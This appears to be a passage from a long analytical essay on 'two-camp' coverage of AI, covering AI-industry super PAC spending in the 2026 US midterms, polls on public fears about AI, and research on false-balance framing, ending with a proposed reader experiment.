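According to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period ends this month. AI agents can now often finish a day's programming, but a person's errands involve many more websites, companies and exceptions. "Fairly general" is also vague enough that the two groups could disagree about whether the test has been met.

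## Campaign money in the 2026 US midterm elections

Kokotajlo's group could list what it agreed on with Narayanan and Kapoor, but campaign donors have to help one candidate or hurt another. Before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, in which voters chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, two donor networks spent tens of millions of dollars on opposite sides of the argument over AI regulation. This spending is the strongest evidence for the two-camp story and the best-supported part of AFP's account of the camps.

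### The two networks

Both networks work through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Each network has one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future came first, in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It took in $50.3 million by the end of that year, according to its official filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, gave $25 million. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026, according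 to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of technology writer Molly White's tracker.

Public First started a few months later to counter it. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its party arms. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's parent nonprofit. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that the money could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, not for politics. The gift can still help campaigns, because paying for education frees other people's money for them. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the network's lead super PAC. Its other donors include a Google DeepMind employee who gave $250,000 and an OpenAI employee who gave $5,000, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

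| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | late 2025 |
| State AI laws | a national framework should replace them | keep them unless Congress passes comprehensive rules |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| What it says it raised, with affiliates | over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by June 2026 |
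| Spending on races in FEC records | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races by October 22 |

The totals the networks gave Axios are much larger than the amounts the public can check. White's tracker lists $80.8 million in donations to Leading the Future's super PACs. Some of the rest may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that, like Public First Action, doesn't have to name its donors.

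### Why an election has two sides

When a super PAC reports an advertisement to the FEC, it must mark the spending as either supporting or opposing a named candidate. Someone who thinks that powerful AI is twenty years away, that alignment is hard and that states should write the rules can explain all this in an essay, but if she gives $1,000 to a super PAC, the money will still be spent for or against a candidate.

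Reporters are therefore accurate when they describe these donors' spending as split between two camps. Stan (2026) does this in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, which covers the networks under the heading "Two camps."

Voters also need news coverage of who backs whom, because they would have trouble finding out from the campaign itself. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, under names that reveal nothing about AI, such as Defending Our Values PAC, and with ads that didn't mention it. A voter who learns that a flattering mailer about a candidate was paid for by investors who want to override state AI laws can take that into account, whatever she thinks about AI timelines. The day before she votes, this would be more useful to her than a long article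 on the four questions that divide experts.

### One primary in Manhattan

The best example of two camps is the June 23 Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Public First spent $13.2 million for him, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

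That one race took about two fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Other reporters gave higher totals for the race because they counted more groups. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (KERA News, 2026) put spending on it by all AI and tech groups at more than $29 million. That article came from NPR, which receives money from Anthropic. One of the extra groups, You Can Push Back, was launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen and spent $3.3 million backing Bores.

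Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. This was nominally a win for Leading the Future, which had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supports AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that Lasher used his victory speech to tell "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

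Rogelberg's headline also overstates how much the companies themselves were fighting. Brockman and OpenAI's investors paid for Leading the Future, and the only AI company among the donors in its 2025 filing is Perplexity.

The networks disagreed less about the law than their spending suggests. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the network supported the RAISE Act, meaning the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed after pressing legislators to weaken its reporting rules and penalties. Bores had wanted a stricter version. Carson, on the other side, accepted that a federal law could override state laws if it was comprehensive. The two networks were arguing about how strict the rules should be and whether states should keep theirs while Congress delays, so CNBC was right that "pro" and "anti" regulation describe them badly.

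Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, gave Rogelberg a better explanation of the spending. He thought the networks were partly signaling to other politicians that leading a push for regulation would bring either punishment or support. If so, Leading the Future had reason to attack Bores, the law's best-known champion, and to leave Lasher alone. The attacks may have backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group on Bores's side of the argument, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous.

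### The results in November

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Bores | $13.2 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | – | Buckhout lost in November |
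| North Carolina 4th, Democratic primary | – | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

In every race in this table outside Manhattan, only one of the two networks spent money. Kovacevich said in June that no race in the country other than Manhattan's had yet drawn spending from both.

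The camps don't match the parties either. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. By late October, Public First had spent $6.5 million supporting Republicans and about $2.4 million supporting Democrats other than Bores. Its support for Bores makes it look like a Democratic network. Negative spending did split by party, with all of Leading the Future's going against Democrats and all of Public First's against Republicans.

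Democrats won control of Congress. Most of the Republicans either network had backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto or AI money behind it lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning. But she counts the AI industry as one camp, and two camps describe this money better. When the Democrat Manny Rutinel beat Evans in Colorado, she listed it as a win for the industry but had to explain that only the Anthropic-backed faction would see it that way.

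The results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, because Republicans who had no help from either network also lost. Win rates are even weaker evidence because, as White has pointed out, industry super PACs often back near-certain winners. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

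### What the advertisements said

Most of the early advertisements did not mention AI. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* described ads about immigration raids, Donald Trump and health care. Think Big attacked Bores because his former employer, the software company Palantir, works for the immigration agency ICE. Bores says he quit over that work. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale supported the network that paid for the ad. Public First's ad for Foushee presented her as a progressive who would stand up to Trump.

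Carson told NBC that AI isn't the first thing on voters' minds and that worries about the cost of living and corruption can't be separated from AI. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's.

A few super PAC ads mentioned AI, but their subject was regulation. One early ad against Bores argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future, which belongs to neither network, promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. None of the super PAC ads in these reports mentioned the risk of AI escaping its makers' control or helping someone build a weapon.

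Candidates' ads had changed by the autumn. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with Democratic ads about holding technology companies to account, compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Some warned of AI's dangers, but the most common theme linked Big Tech and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. The group campaigns for stricter rules and counted only one party's ads, so its report can't show how often the whole campaign mentioned AI risk. Warnings about AI were still a minor theme in its count, even though the group had good reason to look for them.

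### Where the alliances cross

Both parties split over data centres. In Utah, the Republican Karianne Lisonbee campaigned against Representative Blake Moore, also a Republican, over his refusal to oppose a huge project, and lost. In North Carolina, the Democrat Nida Allam wanted a moratorium on data centres, while Foushee said she didn't personally support a proposed one but trusted local officials to decide. Public First, the network on the "caution" side, spent its $1.6 million helping Foushee beat Allam. Public First worries about what powerful models might do, while opponents of data centres worry mostly about electricity bills, water and land, so its choice is surprising only if both concerns are placed on a single line from speed to caution.

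Leading the Future faced the same issue in South Carolina, where it spent the most in the general election. A super PAC it added late, for candidates who favour data centres, spent $2.5 million supporting Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". On election night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

MPR News (2026) reported that a memo by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had warned that data centres were a "sleeper issue" and singled out Ohio. Senator Jon Husted had championed them as the state's lieutenant governor, but had since introduced a bill to protect households from the higher electricity prices they can cause. Husted lost, but data centres were far from the only issue in the race, since crypto groups had spent more than $64 million to help him.

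The networks are most divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws, and both parties have members on each side of that question. Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, told CNBC that an override would be "the foundation of anything we do". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the federal bill that the Tech Oversight Project attacked in June. On the other side, the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell led the effort in July 2025 to remove the penalties for states that regulate AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove them. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was somewhere in between. He saw bipartisan opposition to overriding state laws "with nothing", but noted that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set a minimum federal standard for privacy.

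Alliances on child safety and jobs don't fit neatly into two camps. In October 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, joined Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to propose a ban on AI companion chatbots for minors. The next month, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed that large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. Supporting either bill doesn't require a view on whether alignment is hard. CNBC found that both spending networks also favour protecting children online, so voters can't use the networks' spending to tell candidates apart on that issue.

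### "Doomer" as a weapon

David Sacks turned "doomer" into a term of party politics while he was Trump's adviser on AI. In August 2025, the month Leading the Future launched, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", referring to the prediction that one company's AI would improve itself and leave every rival behind. He pointed out that the leading models were close to one another in ability, which was a fair argument about timelines. In October he instead accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was stoking fear to bend the rules in its favor. He also blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

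Amodei replied a week later in a public statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that SB 53, the California law the company had supported, exempted smaller firms. His reply answers the charge about start-ups better than the one about motives, since a law can exempt small firms and still benefit a large one.

Sacks's two charges also fit together badly, because a company can spread fear to win favourable rules without being afraid itself. The label "doomer" doesn't fit many of the laws in dispute either, since a person can want companies to publish their safety plans without expecting any model to improve itself. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill on AI transparency, and the White House pressed him to drop it. He refused, criticized the AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate,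 and won his race in June.

Sacks has since backed Innovation Council Action, which ABC News reported would spend at least $100 million on the midterms. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), the group planned a scorecard of lawmakers' support for Trump's AI agenda. Such a scorecard rates every lawmaker on one scale, so Hawley's grade would not show voters that he often supports Trump or that he wants strict rules for chatbots.

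Opponents of the industry responded with their own labels. An ad by Jobs and Democracy PAC attacked the "right-wing billionaires" spending against Bores, and after his defeat Bores blamed "AI oligarchs". Leading the Future's donors are very rich, but Larsen, who paid for ads on Bores's side, is also a billionaire.

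## What the public fears, and whether coverage shapes it

Donors funded two sides of a fight over AI regulation in the midterms, but the American public is not evenly divided about AI. In the autumn of 2026, nearly two thirds of adults thought AI was moving too fast, and fewer than one in ten thought it was moving too slowly. The people who thought it was moving too fast would form a "caution" camp only if they had similar reasons, which we can't learn from a question about speed.

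### Questions that ask only about speed

The 64 percent figure comes from a poll of 2,140 adults conducted between September 24 and 28 by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the same poll, 8 percent said "too slowly" and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center found almost the same share in February, when 63 percent of 5,119 adults said "too quickly", 2 percent "too slowly" and 19 percent "at about the right pace", while 16 percent were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an answer, so some of its "about right" and "too slow" responses may come from people with no real opinion.

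In YouGov's (2026) poll for The Economist from May 9 to 11, 71 percent said "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 2 percent "too slow".

Some pollsters offer only two answers and attach a reason to each. Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that in the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23 percent preferred a rapid advance that risked mistakes.

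These two questions build the two-camp story into their answers. A voter who wants fast progress because her father has Parkinson's disease can only choose the option about China. Someone who thinks chatbots are unreliable and someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone both choose "careful", so a reporter can truthfully write that they agree. The Harris question is also lopsided, since few people will choose an answer that accepts mistakes.

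Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. Forty-three percent feared limited regulation more, 33 percent feared strict regulation more, and 23 percent weren't sure. A large majority favored caution in the Fox News poll, but a minority did in this one, where caution meant strict government rules and people could decline to choose. The polls' samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

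| Poll | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Pew, February 2026 | too quickly, right pace, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | too fast, about right, too slow | 71%, 27%, 2% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | careful, or fast to beat China | about 80%, 20% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | get it right, or go fast and risk mistakes | 77%, 23% |
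| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | light rules riskier, strict rules riskier, not sure | 43%, 33%, 23% |

Campaigners ask such questions too. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, reported that nearly three quarters of adults supported "slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI" and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe. The first of these combines speed with regulation, so a person who wants strict rules for companies but doesn't mind how quickly they work has no good answer. The polls on SB 1047 had already shown how much results depend on who writes the question.

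In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about pace differently. It asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and a slight majority said it was. That is closer to a question about timelines, and the answers don't show whether the speed pleases or frightens people.

### What people say they fear

To get around the problem of wording, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked different things. All five sampled people at random, by telephone or from panels that the pollsters had recruited at random. He left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer, because these can be badly wrong. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3 percent when Pew asked a random sample.

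In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the "increased use" of AI in everyday life left them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent were equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). In May, Gallup and Bentley University asked 3,270 adults whether AI did more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent said more harm, 9 percent said more good and 52 percent said equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults in March, and 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good.

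Gallup's middle answer probably accounts for much of the difference. About four times as many people chose "more good" in Quinnipiac's poll as in Gallup's, which suggests that many people who see both sides will pick one when they have to. A newsroom could therefore use a poll like Quinnipiac's to show two camps, or one like Gallup's to show a largely undecided public. Roser's conclusion that negative answers outnumber positive ones however pollsters ask still holds.

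The polls also asked about particular fears:

- **Jobs.** Gallup found 79 percent expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. In Pew's June survey 71 percent expected fewer jobs over 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent expected more.
- **Loss of control.** In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.
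- **False information.** In Pew's survey of August 2024, about two thirds of adults were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and rather more than half about job losses.
- **Personal data.** In Pew's February survey, 71 percent thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Three percent thought it would become more secure.

These percentages don't show that the public fears job losses most, because each comes from a different kind of question. The 79 percent figure is for a forecast, and someone can expect fewer jobs without worrying about it. The 73 percent who worry about human survival are responding to the wording "could potentially", which sets a very low bar. Roser reasonably takes them to believe there is a risk, but their answer doesn't show whether they think the chance is one in two or one in a thousand. In the Forecasting Research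 Institute's panel, members of the public gave lower odds of an AI disaster than the experts did.

Misuse is the hardest fear to classify. A thief who uses AI to steal data and a campaign that uses it to fake a video are both misusing it. But people may also think their data is less secure because companies are careless, and chatbots produce false information even when no one misuses them.

When a poll lets people name only one worry, the ranking depends on which options it offers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 29 percent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 percent about blackouts and 21 percent about lost jobs. The poll also asked about data centres, which may have made people think of electricity.

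When AP-NORC asked adults what the government should do about AI, about eight in ten said keeping it under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. But "human control" can mean stopping a superintelligence from taking over, or having a nurse check the dosage a chatbot recommends before giving a drug.

Jobs are also a major worry outside the United States. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports that a Pew survey in 37 countries found pessimism about employment and economic inequality, and a mix of concern and excitement about AI in general. The worries about jobs and inequality are not about misalignment, and they are not strong evidence of how fast people want AI to develop.

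### Do people who want a slowdown share a reason?

Coverage probably doesn't shape what the public fears, judging by the people the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who pictures self-driving lorries running on the interstate day and night. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, uses AI to write assignments and wants the government to protect children and privacy. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, fears that AI will make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but "the speed doesn't really bother me". Her answer suggests that worrying about AI doesn't necessarily mean wanting to slow it.

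Three interviews are only illustrations, but YouGov's May poll found that the source of pessimism varied with age. Young adults were more likely than older ones to think AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on. Someone with both opinions might want the gains to come more slowly, or at full speed with better unemployment insurance.

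A pollster could find out directly by asking everyone who says "too fast" for their reasons and comparing those reasons with the answers of people who say "about right". Neither AP-NORC's summary nor the AP's story makes that comparison. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* complains more generally that multiple-choice questions flatten people's concerns and contradictions into a single data point. The firm is promoting its own method, which lets people answer at whatever length they like, but open answers would suit this problem well.

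Feelings about AI overlap too. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose as many descriptions as they wanted. The most common were "cautious" (54 percent), "concerned" (47 percent) and "sceptical" (38 percent), followed by "curious". Worry is also common among people who use AI. In August, 48 percent of daily users were worried about it, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

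### Does opinion split by party?

Democrats and Republicans differ over the pace of AI development, but the size of the gap varies a lot from poll to poll. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. The gap was 9 points in YouGov's early May poll and 5 points in another that YouGov (2026) took at the end of that month, in which 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said "too quickly".

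The gap between the parties may have widened during the election campaign. On September 16, Pew published its June results under a title describing Democrats as now the more worried party. Two days later, YouGov began a poll in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The two firms asked different questions, so the trend is uncertain. Pew, which repeats its wording, found a smaller change. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* put the two parties at 50 and 51 percent "more concerned than excited" in June 2025. A year later, the figures were 49 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats.

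Trust has moved further. Rutgers found that 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans were. Nothing about the technology explains the reversal, but a Republican had replaced a Democrat in the White House, and Trump had begun backing the industry. In Pew's February survey, Democrats had likewise become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

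These reversals make the party split look more like a judgement about who is in charge than a disagreement about AI. The parties are much closer on policy. The Rutgers survey found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, and similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that human control and workers should be priorities. Republicans cared more about competing with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment. In a forced-choice question from Napolitan, 48 percent of Republicans called limited regulation the bigger risk, compared with 42 percent of Democrats.

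Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. When AP-NORC asked adults which party they trusted more on the issue, 23 percent said the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

### Evidence that coverage changes opinion

Pew's repeated survey question gives a rough first clue about whether coverage shapes public fear. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. By early August 2023, 52 percent were. Between the two surveys, the pause letter and the statement on extinction came out, and popular English-language news sites began publishing about six times as many AI articles a month as before.

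Bad experiences with ChatGPT could explain at most some of the new worry, because only 18 percent of adults had used it in 2023. Most of the newly worried must have got their impression from the news, social media or friends. A media effect is therefore plausible but not proven. Any such effect must also have soon stopped adding to worry, because the share of adults who are worried has stayed between 50 and 52 percent ever since, through three years in which AI became far more capable and the warnings grew louder.

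Experiments can isolate the effect of what people read. In a 2023 study for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns to raise awareness, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they read or watched a media item about AI and human extinction. Awareness of the danger rose. But a person who has just read about AI wiping out humanity will naturally think of AI when asked what might do so, so the comparison can't show whether the item changed people's minds or was just fresh in their memory. A change measured just after reading may also be gone in a month.

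In much larger experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that such headlines raised worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms. Field's short passages barely changed experts' opinions, perhaps because they had already formed their views. None of these studies varied whether readers saw the debate presented as two camps.

Sukyoung Choi's 2024 experiment, *Temporal Framing in Balanced News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Public Attitudes*, comes closer because its stories were balanced. Choi studied whether it matters where a balanced story places AI's benefits and risks in time, which is related to the question of timelines. But an experiment on timing within balanced stories can't show what readers would have understood from a story structured differently.

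The best evidence on the effect of quoting two opposing sides comes from subjects other than AI. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016), the psychologist Derek Koehler told people how many members of an expert panel took each side of various issues. The experts nearly all agreed on some issues and were split on others. Some participants saw only the counts, while others also saw a comment from one expert on each side.

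People who read the two comments were worse at telling the issues with strong expert agreement from those without it, and they saw less agreement overall. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where nearly all the experts agreed. They could see the count throughout, so the comments outweighed information that should have corrected their impressions.

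Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke had found something similar in a 2013 experiment on vaccines. Readers of an article that balanced claims for and against a link with autism were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to believe that medical experts were divided. More recently, Megan Imundo and David Rapp tested balanced reports on climate change and found that telling readers where the weight of the evidence lay helped.

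This applies quite well to disagreements about the pace of AI. When AI Impacts asked researchers about the next five years, four in five chose the current speed or one step faster or slower. A report that quotes one researcher who wants much slower progress and another who wants it much faster would represent only the remaining fifth. Koehler's result suggests that readers would see a deeper split than exists, even if the reporter included the percentages.

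Research on perceived consensus applies poorly to the danger of extinction, because experts do disagree about it and a reader who concludes they are divided is right. There is also no clean count to print beside the quotations, since the median estimate changed from 5 to 10 percent with the wording of the question. Koehler and his successors measured how much disagreement readers saw, not whether readers understood what the disagreement was about, which is the complaint about the two-camp story.

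### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have compared how readers respond to a two-camp account of an AI dispute and to one that identifies the specific questions behind the disagreement. The claim that two-camp coverage misleads readers therefore rests on analogy and close reading of the articles, so an editor could reasonably doubt it.

A test would not be hard to run. The invented committee report from earlier, in which Olsen fears that people will lose control of AI, Nair complains about faulty hospital software and Reyes opposes the bill, could serve as one of the stories. Each participant would read one of three versions, chosen at random:

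- **Two camps:** the report as it stands, with Olsen and Nair for the bill and Reyes against it.
- **Cruxes:** the same report with a sentence of explanation for each speaker. Olsen expects very powerful AI within ten years and doubts that anyone can make it safe. Nair doesn't expect it, and cares about the products hospitals already use. Reyes expects it too but trusts engineers to control it.
- **Padding:** the two-camp report with three extra sentences about the committee's history, so that a better result for the crux version can't be due to its length.

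A week before the reading, the researchers would ask all the participants what worries them most about AI. Afterward they would ask whether the bill in the story would do anything about that worry. This question usually has a right answer. The bill covers only the largest models, so it would do something about losing control of AI but probably nothing about hospital software. Judges who don't know which version a participant read would decide the doubtful cases in advance. Participants would also say what they think each speaker believes and how divided they think experts are, which would connect the results to Koehler's.

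The test needs a fairly large sample because a single article is likely to have a small effect. If half the readers of the padded version judge the bill correctly, detecting a rise to 60 percent among readers of the crux version would take about 390 people per version. Detecting a rise to 55 percent would take about 1,570 per version, or 4,700 altogether. These figures assume the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The researchers should use several disputes, including one unrelated to AI, and question everyone again two weeks later.

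If readers of all three versions judge the bill equally well, the two-camp story may still be untidy, but the omission did them no harm that this test can measure. If the crux readers do better on the day but no better two weeks later, one good article makes little lasting difference. The next step would then be to send people a story a week for a few months, which is closer to how people follow the news.

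An editor would also object that people won't finish the version with the explanations. So some participants should read the stories on an ordinary news page that they are free to leave, to check whether the three extra sentences drive away the readers who need them.
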